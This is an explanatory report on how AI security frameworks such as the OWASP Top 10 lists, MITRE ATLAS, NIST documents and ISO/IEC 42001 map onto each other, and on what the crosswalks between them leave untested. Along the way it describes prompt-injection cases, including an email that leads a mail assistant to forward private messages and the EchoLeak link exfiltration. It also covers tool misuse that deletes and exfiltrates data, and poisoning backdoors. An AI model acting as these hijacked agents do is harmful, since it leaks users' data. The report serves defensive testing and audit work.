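# How AI Security Testing Frameworks Map onto Each Other, and What They Leave Untested

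## What are the main AI security frameworks, and why are they mapped onto each other?

An AI security framework is a published list, guide or standard for planning or judging the security of AI systems. The best-known publishers are OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security; MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government; the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Companies that sell AI and cloud services also publish their own frameworks. The frameworks overlap, but their entries may be risks, attackers' methods or duties for an organisation's management. A company that must comply with several frameworks needs to know which entries in one correspond to which entries in another. A table of these correspondences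 is called a crosswalk.

Most recent work concerns both applications built around a large language model (LLM, the kind of program behind chatbots) and agents, which are LLMs that can call tools and take actions as well as produce text.

### The attacks

Prompt injection is text written by an attacker that a model follows as an instruction. It is direct if the user types it, and indirect if it arrives in a document, web page or tool output. Language models are vulnerable because they receive the developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved document as one stream of text, and predict what comes next. They have no equivalent of a database's "parameterised query", which keeps commands separate from values so that the database never interprets a user's input as a command. For that reason, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in *Prompt injection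 is not SQL injection* that developers may never be able to mitigate the attack completely.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. It differs from prompt injection, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. A user who talks a chatbot into giving forbidden advice has jailbroken it, and no outsider's text is involved. When text in an email makes an assistant forward a file, that is prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because forwarding files is an ordinary task that safety training doesn't teach models to refuse.

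In data poisoning, an attacker alters the data that a model learns from or later retrieves. This can create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Respan, which sells AI testing software, points out in its guide *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) that routine testing misses such backdoors.

Model extraction and membership inference can both work through ordinary queries. An attacker extracts a model by collecting its answers to many queries and training a copy on them. In membership inference, the attacker tries to learn whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in the training data. Models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on, so higher confidence can indicate that the record was included.

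Denial of service makes a system unavailable or too expensive to keep running. LLM applications are exposed to the second outcome because a request that costs the attacker almost nothing can trigger a lot of computation. Limiting the number of requests does not help much if each permitted request is expensive to process.

Tool misuse is specific to agents and occurs when an agent uses a tool it legitimately holds for a harmful purpose. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the co-lead of OWASP's list for agents, describes a tool that accepts plain-language requests to clear out old items. An attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old and delete them. The agent then sends the affected data out through an email tool it also has permission to use. Access rules alone do not catch this attack because every step stays within the agent's permissions.

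### What each framework lists

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is a list of risks. OWASP (2026) published the current edition in August. Prompt injection comes first in the order that SC Media gives, ahead of sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Supply chain is fourth and data and model poisoning fifth, and after them come unbounded consumption and misinformation. The last three entries are hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling. Several of these names need a gloss:

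- Excessive agency means that a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires.
- Unbounded consumption is uncontrolled use of the model, and takes in both denial of service and model extraction.
- Hidden context exposure is the leaking of instructions and other background text that the application feeds to the model.
- Vector and embedding weaknesses are flaws in the similarity search that picks out documents for the model to read.
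- Improper output handling means passing the model's output unchecked to another program.

OWASP uses the word "risk" loosely. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) defines a threat as a potential source of harm, and a risk as the likelihood that a threat will exploit a weakness, together with the severity of the result. By that standard, the OWASP entries are a mixture. Prompt injection is an attack, excessive agency is a design weakness, and misinformation is a bad outcome that can occur without an attacker. A single incident can therefore fall under several entries.

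Prompt injection's first place in the ranking reflects a judgement about priority rather than a measured frequency. According to Respan, the community's vote determined three quarters of the ranking, and 7,714 recorded incidents determined the rest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would drop out of the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because teams defend against it so hard that few clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the attack may also be less common than its reputation suggests.

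OWASP (2025) added a companion list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Its entries, labelled ASI01 to ASI10, are agent goal hijack, tool misuse and exploitation, identity and privilege abuse, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure inter-agent communication, cascading failures, human–agent trust exploitation, and rogue agents. According to Respan, the LLM list is intended for models that are a component inside an application, and the agentic list for models that have tools, memory between sessions and effects on other systems. Many real incidents fall on the border between the two, and OWASP advises reading both.

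MITRE ATLAS catalogues what attackers do. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes it as a knowledge base of tactics, techniques and mitigations. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an operation, such as setting up resources for later use (Resource Development). A technique is one way of pursuing that goal. ATLAS also includes case studies of how techniques combine in actual or demonstrated attacks. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, counts 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so these counts go out of date quickly.

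NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy (AI 100-2) classifies attacks, mainly to establish a shared vocabulary. It treats predictive systems, such as classifiers, separately from generative ones. Within each group, it sorts attacks by the attacker's aim, the stage of the system's life cycle when the attack happens, and the attacker's knowledge and access. The aims are to disrupt availability, corrupt the system's integrity, breach privacy or, with generative models, get around restrictions on misuse.

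Two other documents describe how an organisation should manage risk, rather than listing attacks. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and groups its advice under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess its risks, choose controls (measures that prevent, detect or limit harm), audit itself and correct what it finds. An outside body can certify that it meets the standard. Vendor frameworks mix these kinds of content. For example, Google's Secure AI Framework pairs a map of risks with controls against them.

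### One email, six descriptions

An example from OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (number three in the 2026 list) illustrates the differences. A personal assistant has access to a user's mailbox to summarise incoming messages, but the mail extension the developer installed can also send messages. An attacker emails the user a message with a hidden instruction. When the assistant reads it, it searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards that information to the attacker.

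| Framework | Name for the attack | What a tester gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Prompt Injection (LLM01) for the hidden instruction; Excessive Agency (LLM03) for the needless power to send | A scenario to try and fixes to look for |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) | Examples and mitigations for agents |
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001), after Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) | Attacker's steps to imitate |
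| NIST adversarial machine learning taxonomy | Indirect prompt injection with a privacy aim | Terms for stating the attacker's aim and access |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No specific name | Advice to evaluate and document security |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No specific name | A duty to assess the risk, treat it and keep records |

A tester working from the OWASP entry would send the assistant a message containing a harmless planted instruction, ask for a summary, and watch whether the assistant acts on the instruction. The tester would also check for the three fixes that OWASP proposes: an extension that can only read mail, a login with read-only access, and a rule that the user must press "send" on every draft. OWASP also mentions capping the rate of outgoing mail, but only to reduce the damage. The entry has no scoring rule, so the tester decides how many messages to try and what counts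 as a failure.

ATLAS leads to a somewhat different test. MITRE's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* describes planted text that can stay in a system for a long time and affect several users and AI tools, and it lists email as one way in. A tester following this description would leave the planted email in place and check later sessions and other assistants that read the same mail. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE and its industry partners have written playbooks with supporting code for emulating threats to AI systems, and that the initial scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

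The two management frameworks are much less specific. An organisation could carry out a careful risk assessment under either one without testing a hidden instruction in an email, if nobody on the team thought of it.

The OWASP example is close to a real case. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, analyses a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a single crafted email could make the assistant leak data without a click from the victim. Sotiropoulos uses a variant of it to illustrate ASI01. Unlike in the OWASP example, where the data leaves in a sent message, the EchoLeak attack leaked data through a link and had to get around a filter that redacts links. A tester who treated OWASP's scenario as the complete test would focus on the send function and might pass an assistant that leaks through links. The relevant OWASP entry for such leaks is improper output handling, at the bottom of the same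 list.

### Who uses crosswalks

Frameworks can name or classify the same attack differently. Model extraction is called "model exfiltration" in OWASP's *Input threats*, while the OWASP Top 10 treats it as one consequence of unbounded consumption. Someone searching either document for "model extraction" could wrongly conclude that the document omits the attack. Crosswalks between frameworks exist partly to prevent that mistake. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), released in September, connects 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks.

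Testers use crosswalks to plan scope. A team that has organised its work around the OWASP list can look up the corresponding ATLAS techniques, find attacks it had not planned to try, and report the results under whichever names the client uses. For each risk entry, Respan advises naming the system feature that makes the risk reachable, such as a document search or a memory store. It also advises separating tests that need only a conversation with the system from those that need access to the data and the build process, such as tests for poisoning. Finally, it recommends recording the edition of the list, since LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and means unbounded consumption in 2026.

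Crosswalks appeal to auditors because they make it easier to reuse evidence. A configuration record showing that the mail assistant can only read messages is relevant to OWASP's excessive agency entry, and it may also satisfy an access-control requirement in a general security standard. With a crosswalk, the auditor can collect the record once and file it under both. The instructions for an earlier version of OWASP's table, *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, describe a report that auditors can import into their compliance software for this purpose.

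When a supplier shows buyers an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, they can use a crosswalk to see how it relates to a risk such as prompt injection. The crosswalk can point them to the closest requirements. But the certificate covers the supplier's management system, so it is not evidence that anyone attacked the product and failed.

### Named, controlled, tested

When people say that a framework "covers" an attack, they may mean that the framework names the attack, that it contains a control against the attack, or that a test for the attack exists. Any of these can be true without the others.

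An attack can have a name and no linked defence. MITRE maintains a separate catalogue of defensive measures, D3FEND, which connects attacks to defences through the digital objects that both affect. MITRE's entry *Indirect* in that catalogue gives the ATLAS identifier and definition of indirect prompt injection, but lists no such objects, and so no defence is attached. (ATLAS itself does contain mitigations, so the hole is in this catalogue only.)

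Controls can work against attacks that nobody has named. If the mail assistant cannot send or delete anything, it cannot do so by mistake or under any attack, known or unknown. OWASP defines excessive agency with this in mind, as a vulnerability that exists regardless of what causes the model to malfunction. But having a control is still weak evidence of safety. Microsoft already had a classifier to detect injected prompts, and EchoLeak's crafted email evaded it.

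A test needs a procedure and a rule for telling a pass from a failure, as well as a name and a control. OWASP keeps this material separate from its lists of risks. Its *AI Exchange*, a 384-page guide, has a separate chapter on testing, and OWASP also publishes an AI Testing Guide and a red-teaming guide (red teaming means imitating an attacker to find weaknesses). Even with a procedure, results can vary. Srivastava and colleagues note that the usual measure, the share of attack attempts that succeed, applies to one session and may not be reproducible, so they suggest repeating the runs.

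The tables in the *GenAI Security Crosswalk* show which controls from one framework address a given vulnerability in another. They don't show whether a test exists for the corresponding attack, or whether anyone has run that test on a particular system.

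## How is a crosswalk made, and what does a match in it mean?

A row in a crosswalk can mean anything from "these two entries have the same content" to "a reader of one may want to look at the other". The meaning depends on choices people made while building the table. In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477), Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) set out NIST's method for making those choices explicit. They wrote it mainly for cybersecurity and privacy documents but expect it to work for any kind of information.

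### Building the table

The makers of a crosswalk first choose two documents and a level of detail. For example, NIST's catalogue of general security controls, SP 800-53, groups its controls into 20 families, and some controls have enhancements. Mapping to the 20 families is quick but gives the reader little information, while mapping to every enhancement may take too long. Scarfone and colleagues ask mappers to write down their assumptions before they judge any pairs: who will use the table and why, which kinds of entry it compares, which direction it maps, and how exhaustive it will be.

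They also advise mappers to record only the strongest direct relationships, because a table full of weak connections doesn't help set priorities. That is sensible, but it makes an empty cell ambiguous. The other document may not cover the subject, or the mapper may have thought the connection too weak to list.

Gaps in one of the two documents are even harder to see. NIST runs a public catalogue of mappings to its own documents, and its *National OLIR Program* (2024) sets out the template for submissions. Every entry in the NIST document has a row, which the mapper leaves blank if the other document has no counterpart. An entry that exists only in the other document gets no row. The mapper instead sets the "Comprehensive" field to "No" for the whole table, so the table doesn't identify which attacks NIST's document lacks.

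Some documents also differ in ways that a table of entries can't express. In *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, Dhiman (2026) argues that crosswalks between ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act, which is binding law, obscure differences in legal status, in what each document governs, and in what counts as risk. For example, the Act treats a system as high-risk largely because its purpose appears on a list, whereas NIST's framework has organisations measure risk in context. The same system can therefore be high-risk under the Act and score modestly under NIST's framework, even though a crosswalk pairs their risk-assessment entries.

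The next choice is how to describe the relationships. In the simplest style, which NIST calls a "concept crosswalk", the table lists pairs and says nothing about how they relate. (In ordinary usage, "crosswalk" includes the more detailed styles too.) A set-theory mapping gives each pair one of five relationships. The examples here are illustrative:

| Relationship of A to B | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
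| Equal | Same content, perhaps in different words | A: model extraction; B: model exfiltration |
| Subset of | B contains all of A and more | A: indirect prompt injection; B: prompt injection |
| Superset of | A contains all of B and more | A: prompt injection; B: indirect prompt injection |
| Intersects with | They overlap, and each has content the other lacks | A: unbounded consumption, which includes model extraction; B: denial of service, which includes crashes from a single malformed request |
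| No relationship | No overlap | A: membership inference; B: excessive agency |

The mapper must also state whether the comparison is syntactic (based on wording alone), semantic (based on meaning) or functional (based on the results of carrying out the two entries). This choice can change the answer. For example, NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks have nearly identical entries on managing identities, except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The entries intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if both documents use those words for the same people.

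A mapper can add a strength score from 0 to 10. Equal entries get 10 and unrelated ones get 0, but NIST prescribes no method for choosing the numbers in between, which leaves a lot of room for judgement. Under Govern 1.2, an entry in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, organisations should build the characteristics of trustworthy AI into their policies. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, pairs this entry with a control on publishing cybersecurity and data protection policies (strength 8) and another on making AI systems reliable, safe, fair and secure (strength 5). The mapper seems to have treated policy-writing as the main point. Someone who thought the main point was trustworthy AI could easily reverse the two scores.

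Set relationships don't suit a row that joins an attack to a control. A read-only mail login, for example, limits what a successful prompt injection can do, but neither is part of the other. Scarfone and colleagues offer "supportive" relationships for entries where one helps achieve the other. The supporting entry may be one example of how to achieve the other, an integral part of it, or a prerequisite for it. The difference matters to auditors because an organisation can skip an "example of" and still reach the goal, but it can't skip an integral part. Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that even these types don't provide for mapping a technology's components to threats and countermeasures. They allow custom types for such cases, but someone has to define them.

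The mapper then works through the pairs and writes down a reason for each match, so that others can dispute it. Scarfone and colleagues recommend starting with a representative sample and asking other experts to review it, which catches one person's bias before it affects the whole table. For its public catalogue, NIST screens each submission and invites comments for 30 days. But when an outside party maps a document that NIST doesn't own, NIST does not validate the mapping's claims, according to Keller, Quinn and colleagues (2024), in *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program*.

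### Direction, breadth and chains

Suppose framework A has 10 broad entries, including prompt injection, and framework B has 40 narrow techniques. Thirty of B's techniques are ways of delivering a prompt injection, and the other ten match nothing in A. A crosswalk between the two has 30 rows, all leading to A's prompt injection entry. It gives a match for 75% of B's techniques but only 10% of A's entries. A match percentage therefore means very little unless it is clear which framework it describes.

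The 30 rows are also easy to misuse. Each one shows that a technique is a kind of prompt injection. A team that has run one test under A's prompt injection entry might use the crosswalk to mark all 30 techniques as tested, although it has tried only one. This would be justified only if the test for the broad entry included every technique.

Chains of matches cause a different problem. Suppose three frameworks contain these entries:

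- A: The assistant's login can read the mailbox but cannot change it.
- B: The system has no more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires.
- C: A user confirms every payment that the assistant makes.

A and C each achieve part of B, so a crosswalk can reasonably match A to B and B to C. But A and C are otherwise unrelated, so an organisation that combined the two matches to link A to C would wrongly treat its mailbox settings as evidence that users confirm payments.

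Some chains do hold. If A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C. Equal entries can also form a chain, as long as every link has the same basis. If A equals B in meaning and B equals C in effect, nothing follows about A and C. A chain fails when the middle entry is broader than both outer ones, as in the payment example, or when the links are only overlaps. If a crosswalk lists pairs without relationship types, readers can't tell from it which chains hold.

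NIST's catalogue includes a tool that builds these chains automatically. Keller and colleagues describe the results as unverified and useful only as a starting point. In one of their examples, a requirement in NIST's SP 800-171 leads through one control in SP 800-53 to four entries in the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. The analyst still has to compare the requirement with those four entries, but doesn't have to read the whole framework.

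### Turning matches into a coverage score

People often reduce a crosswalk to one number, the share of known attacks that a framework covers. To calculate it, they need a reference list of attacks, a score for how well the framework addresses each one, and a threshold above which the score counts:

Coverage = number of reference attacks scoring at or above the threshold ÷ number of reference attacks

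The weighted version gives some attacks more importance than others:

Weighted coverage = total weight of the attacks scoring at or above the threshold ÷ total weight of all reference attacks

The constructed example below scores how well a framework covers each of ten attacks. An attack scores 0 if the framework has no relevant entry, 1 if a broader entry covers the attack without naming it, 2 if the framework names and describes it, and 3 if the framework also supplies a test with a rule for passing. The example uses two sets of weights, one for a public chatbot without tools and one for a company whose agents read mail and exchange messages.

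| Attack | Score | Chatbot weight | Agent weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prompt injection | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Training data poisoning | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Model extraction | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Membership inference | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Requests designed to run up costs | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Tool misuse | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Poisoning of an agent's memory | 1 | 0 | 3 |
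| Forged messages between agents | 0 | 0 | 3 |

These scores produce nine different results:

| Threshold | Unweighted | Chatbot weights | Agent weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (some relevant entry) | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| 2 (named and described) | 50% | 75% | 40% |
| 3 (comes with a test) | 20% | 45% | 10% |

The same framework's coverage of the attacks can range from 10% to 100% without any change in the scores. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise 100% coverage to a company for which the relevant figure is 10%.

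The reference list matters as much as the threshold. Splitting its entry for direct prompt injection into six variants that all score 3 would raise unweighted coverage at threshold 2 from 50% to 67% (10 of 15), although the framework would be no better than before. Individual scores can also matter a lot. If a second rater decided that the framework only implies indirect prompt injection and gave it 1 instead of 2, coverage at threshold 2 with the agent weights would fall from 40% to 20%.

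### Measuring agreement between raters

One judgement can halve a score, so it matters whether a second person would make the same judgements. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of pairs on which two raters give the same answer. It is misleading when most pairs don't match, which is normal in a crosswalk. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs and each find 10 matches, 5 of them in common. They agree on those 5 and on 85 non-matches, so their percentage agreement is 90%, but they agree on only a third of the 15 pairs that either rater called a match.

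Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each rater says "match" 10% of the time, so by chance they would both say it on 1% of pairs (0.1 × 0.1) and both say "no match" on 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If each rater had found 50 matches, with 45 in common, percentage agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

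The method behind a crosswalk can matter even more than the rater. *Your ATs to Ts* (Hamer, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) made one crosswalk in four ways, linking attack techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, the general cybersecurity catalogue on which ATLAS is modelled, to 73 tasks for protecting the software supply chain. One method followed chains of existing mappings, another asked a language model about each pair, a third used ATT&CK's own list of mitigations, and the fourth used 106 reports on three real attacks. Agreement among the methods was only 0.1 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows more than two raters. At least three methods supported just 251 of the 4,458 candidate matches. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, since reports on three attacks can't reveal every useful defence. But a table made with a single method would have depended heavily on which one was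 used.

Human raters did much better on a narrower task. When Hamer and colleagues extended the table, two researchers independently judged 437 candidates and reached a kappa of 0.85. A third person settled their 26 disagreements, which implies raw agreement of about 94%. The candidates were a favourable selection, though, because each had already come up in the attack reports and in at least one other method.

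Some AI crosswalks report no measure of agreement between coders. *UGAF-ITS* (2026), a crosswalk of AI governance frameworks for transport systems, presents mappings that were coded without an independent check. It describes a plan for two outside practitioners to code a sample of 30 obligations, with a target kappa of at least 0.70. Until that is done, readers can see how the mapping rules were applied but can't tell whether other people would apply them the same way.

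### Mappings made by language models

The crosswalk by Hamer and colleagues has 14,819 possible pairs, which helps explain why organisations give this work to language models. A model can produce a complete table in minutes, with a plausible reason for every row. *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Voicu, 2026), published in July 2026 by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a method for checking these tables. The main difficulty is that there is usually no authoritative mapping to check them against. Voicu points out that no trusted authority has issued a mapping from the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a list of 243 control objectives, to NIST's documents. The Alliance supplies its own mappings from the matrix to ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's guidance on generative AI, but these are also expert judgements.

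Voicu's method has five tests and draws on psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, where researchers have long had to check imperfect instruments without knowing the true values. In a demonstration, a model sorted 20 controls from the matrix into the categories of FAIR-CAM, which classifies controls by their function, such as preventing losses or supporting decisions.

| Test | What it checks | Result |
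| --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence | Agreement with human experts | Pass: kappa of 0.847 with one expert |
| Consistency | Use of categories that exist, in permitted combinations | Pass: no violations of 82 rules |
| Convergent validity | Agreement with a mapping derived by another route | Fail: 7 of 11 controls, kappa of 0.463 |
| Adversarial discrimination | Telling apart controls with similar wording and different functions | Fail: 3 of 8 pairs |
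| Stability and sensitivity | Same answer after rewording, new answer after a change of meaning | Marginal: 79% stable after rewording; every change of meaning detected |

The adversarial result is the most worrying for security testing because the model often couldn't distinguish controls that assess a threat from controls that resist it. In a crosswalk, that mistake could make an attack look blocked when the organisation has only promised to monitor it. Overall kappa can be high despite these mistakes, because most controls are not close to that boundary.

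The convergent validity failure is harder to interpret. Voicu derived the comparison mapping by chaining through a third document, the CIS Controls, so some of the four disagreements may come from the chain rather than the model. The coherence pass is also weaker than it looks. Voicu's standard is that a model should agree with experts as well as they agree with one another, and measuring that takes more than one expert. Voicu also reports a combined kappa of 0.924 for three runs of the model and the expert, but half of the pairings in that figure compare the model with itself. The demonstration covers only 20 controls, so it shows that the tests can find faults but not how common the faults are.

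The choice of model also matters. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026) had five models compare AI policy documents under 15 headings and score their similarity from 0 to 5. The models received identical instructions, but their scores differed substantially. Three human experts also scored two pairs of documents, and the models' scores differed from theirs by 1 to 2 points on average. All five models were open-weight, some were small, and none received a detailed scoring guide, so a stronger model with better instructions might come closer to the experts' scores.

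Semitsu and colleagues found that the three experts mostly agreed, but their security scores are a reason for caution. For security across the AI life cycle, all three gave one pair of documents a 3, but they gave the other pair 0, 2 and 3. The experts had also seen a model's summaries and comparison before scoring, which may have made their scores more similar.

Hamer and colleagues report that their chosen model, GPT-4o-mini, gave the same answer as two human raters on 82% of a 150-pair sample. Like any percentage agreement, that figure calls for caution. Their finished table links only 330 of the 14,819 possible pairs, so a rater who always answered "no" would agree with the table about 98% of the time.

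Voicu recommends that organisations already using model-made tables start with a sample of 20 to 30 controls that includes every category. A qualified analyst classifies the controls without seeing the model's classifications, and the organisation compares the two sets using kappa.

Another approach lets a model propose matches and uses fixed rules to reject bad ones. *AspisAI* (Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues, 2026) accepts a proposed match only if both entries exist, the relationship type is permitted, and the match is consistent with references NIST has published. The rules catch invented entries reliably. But the last rule needs a published mapping to check against, so it can't help with two documents that nobody has mapped before.

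## What do the published crosswalks connect, and what do they leave out?

OWASP published two crosswalks for AI security in 2026. The larger connects its lists of AI risks to other frameworks, and the smaller connects its list of risks for agents to AIUC-1, a standard for auditing and insuring agents. NIST also hosts tables that link its AI Risk Management Framework to ISO standards and to law. These crosswalks work best when both sides describe an attack or a specific technical control, and they lose most of their content when they match an attack to a general management duty.

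### The OWASP crosswalk and its forerunner

Emmanuel Guilherme Junior, who leads OWASP's work on data security for generative AI, started the larger crosswalk as a GitHub repository called GenAI-Security-Crosswalk. The April 2026 version, *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, took its entries from the top ten for LLM applications, the top ten for agents, and GenAI Data Security Risks, which has 21 entries on threats to data such as training sets, document stores and agents' memories. By June, OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative* had taken over the crosswalk and added a framework.

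| Version | Entries | Source lists | Frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | 41 | LLM (10), agentic (10), data security (21) | 20 |
| June 2026 | 41 | The same three | 21 |
| September 2026 | 51 | Four | 25 |

OWASP's page for the September release gives the totals without naming the four lists. If the three older lists kept their lengths, the new list has ten entries. That isn't enough to identify it, because OWASP publishes several top-ten lists.

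The growth in frameworks may be smaller than it looks. The April total was 20, but the files in that version also covered four documents outside the total: STRIDE (a scheme that sorts threats into six categories), the CWE and CVE catalogues of software flaws, OWASP's AI Testing Guide, and OWASP's AIVSS severity scale. If the September total includes these four, there may be only one new framework.

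Some matches in OWASP's crosswalk are not controls, although OWASP describes it as leading from vulnerabilities to controls. ATLAS mainly provides attackers' techniques, and CWE provides the root causes of flaws. MAESTRO, a threat model from the Cloud Security Alliance, identifies the part of the system where a risk originates, so that a company knows which team should fix it. An entry could have matches in all three and still have no control against it.

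### What a tick means

The April version summarises its matches in a grid of 20 frameworks by three lists, and all 60 cells contain a tick. The grid has no strength scores and none of the relationship types that NIST recommends, so readers can't use it to find entries with weak matches or no match. A tick seems to mean only that a mapping file exists for that list and framework.

The repository's web app grades the user's evidence, not the matches. A company selects the frameworks it follows, and the app shows its gaps. The result is "self-assessed" if the company only ticked boxes, "partially validated" if it uploaded some output from testing tools, and "tool-validated" once evidence backs at least 20 entries. A company can therefore earn the top grade with no evidence for 21 of the 41 entries. Compliance reports also count as evidence, so the evidence for the other 20 needn't all come from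 attacking the system.

The list of mapping files is more informative than the grid. The LLM and agentic lists each have a file that maps their entries to the AI Testing Guide. The LLM file includes pass criteria, and the agentic file contains 50 test cases. The data security list has no such file, although it supplies more than half of the 41 entries.

The repository also includes material for running three red-teaming tools, Garak, PyRIT and LAAF. Its directory listing and its table of LAAF's attack stages link these tools to 11 of the 41 entries, only two of them from the data security list. The real number may be higher, because the repository itemises only 16 of the 25 test profiles it advertises. The April version matches every data security entry to 21 documents, but most of those entries have no test attached.

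The April files use the 2025 numbering of the LLM list, which OWASP has since changed, so a team that combines these files with the new edition must match entries by name. OWASP (2026) announced that the new edition has its own expanded mappings to NIST, ATLAS, CWE and the agentic list.

### Following three entries

*Framework Mapping and Comparison*, a guide separate from OWASP's crosswalk, pairs prompt injection with the ATLAS technique of the same name (AML.T0051) and with a broader one for crafting adversarial data (AML.T0043). The first match gives testers a more detailed account of the same attack. The second is much less helpful because it also covers other attacks, such as crafting data to fool an image classifier.

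The April crosswalk matches identity and privilege abuse, the third entry on the agentic list, to the control on privileged access rights (A.8.2) in ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security. It treats agents' accounts and keys as privileged access under that control. An auditor can compare what an agent's login permits with what the agent's job requires. This check doesn't reproduce an attack, but it can find the excess permissions that an attacker would use.

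The matches for memory and context poisoning, the sixth agentic entry, are less useful. The April version matches every agentic entry to A.5.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, on the process for assessing an AI system's impact, and to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight. Because these matches are the same for poisoned memories and forged messages between agents, they can't help anyone choose a test for either one.

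The repository does give a reason for relying on human oversight. Removing it raises the average AIVSS severity of the agentic entries by 1.79 points and moves seven of the ten from High to Critical. These scores compare two assumed scenarios and don't measure actual losses, but oversight plausibly helps against most of the list. It is a weaker defence against human–agent trust exploitation, where the attacker succeeds by getting the human overseer to trust the agent too much.

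The match to NIST's framework is harder to explain. The April version maps its policy on agents' autonomy to Govern 1.7, which covers procedures for retiring AI systems safely. The mapper may have been thinking of the ability to shut an agent down, but the match has no written explanation.

The crosswalk from RAND, a US research organisation, has matches as loose as OWASP's. It matches a single duty, to provide clear ways of reporting harmful outputs and to offer a bounty for jailbreaks, to five entries from OWASP lists, including prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure. RAND reasons that companies can fix the problems people report, which reduces the risk. But when the mail assistant reads a hidden instruction and forwards private messages to an attacker, the user may see nothing wrong and so have nothing to report. A bounty restricted to jailbreaks would not reward an outsider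 for finding the flaw either, because this attack is not a jailbreak.

### AIUC-1 and the agentic list

AIUC-1 is named after the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which works on insurance for AI agents. Gaps in such a standard can affect insurance as well as security. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by AIUC, advises insurers to consider which standards their customers have been audited against. It also suggests that reinsurers encourage insurers to treat certain standards as a sign of lower risk, and possibly as a minimum condition for cover.

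OWASP's *AIUC-1* (May 2026) maps AIUC-1's requirements and the list of agentic risks to each other. A company that follows AIUC-1 can look up which agentic risks its controls address, and a company working from the list can look up the relevant AIUC-1 requirements. Unlike with a one-way table, readers can therefore find gaps in both documents.

The crosswalk also includes a gap analysis, which identifies eight priority areas where AIUC-1 may need new or expanded requirements. OWASP names five of them in its summary but doesn't assign the missing requirements to individual risks, so the last column below is an inference from the requirements' names.

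| Area | What a requirement might involve | Agentic risks it would bear on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent identity | A verifiable identity and separate permissions for each agent | Identity and privilege abuse; insecure inter-agent communication |
| Runtime containment | Limits on what a running agent can reach, and a way to stop it | Unexpected code execution; cascading failures; rogue agents |
| Architectural monitoring | Watching the connections between agents and tools as well as each agent's output | Cascading failures; rogue agents |
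| Supply chain attestation | Signed proof of where a model or tool came from | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| Schema controls | Fixed formats that messages and tool calls must follow | Tool misuse; insecure inter-agent communication |

OWASP lists tool misuse, identity abuse, inter-agent communication, cascading failures and rogue agents among the threats that existing AIUC-1 controls align with, so "partly met" is a fair description. For example, vetting a tool's supplier is useful, but a company that does so might still have no proof that the tool its agent loads today is the one it vetted.

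In April, the larger crosswalk had a tick where AIUC-1 meets the agentic list. A month later, the gap analysis, which was devoted to that pair, found eight areas that needed work. Both can be correct, but the tick doesn't mean that AIUC-1 covers the agentic risks.

### ISO/IEC 42001, NIST and the EU AI Act

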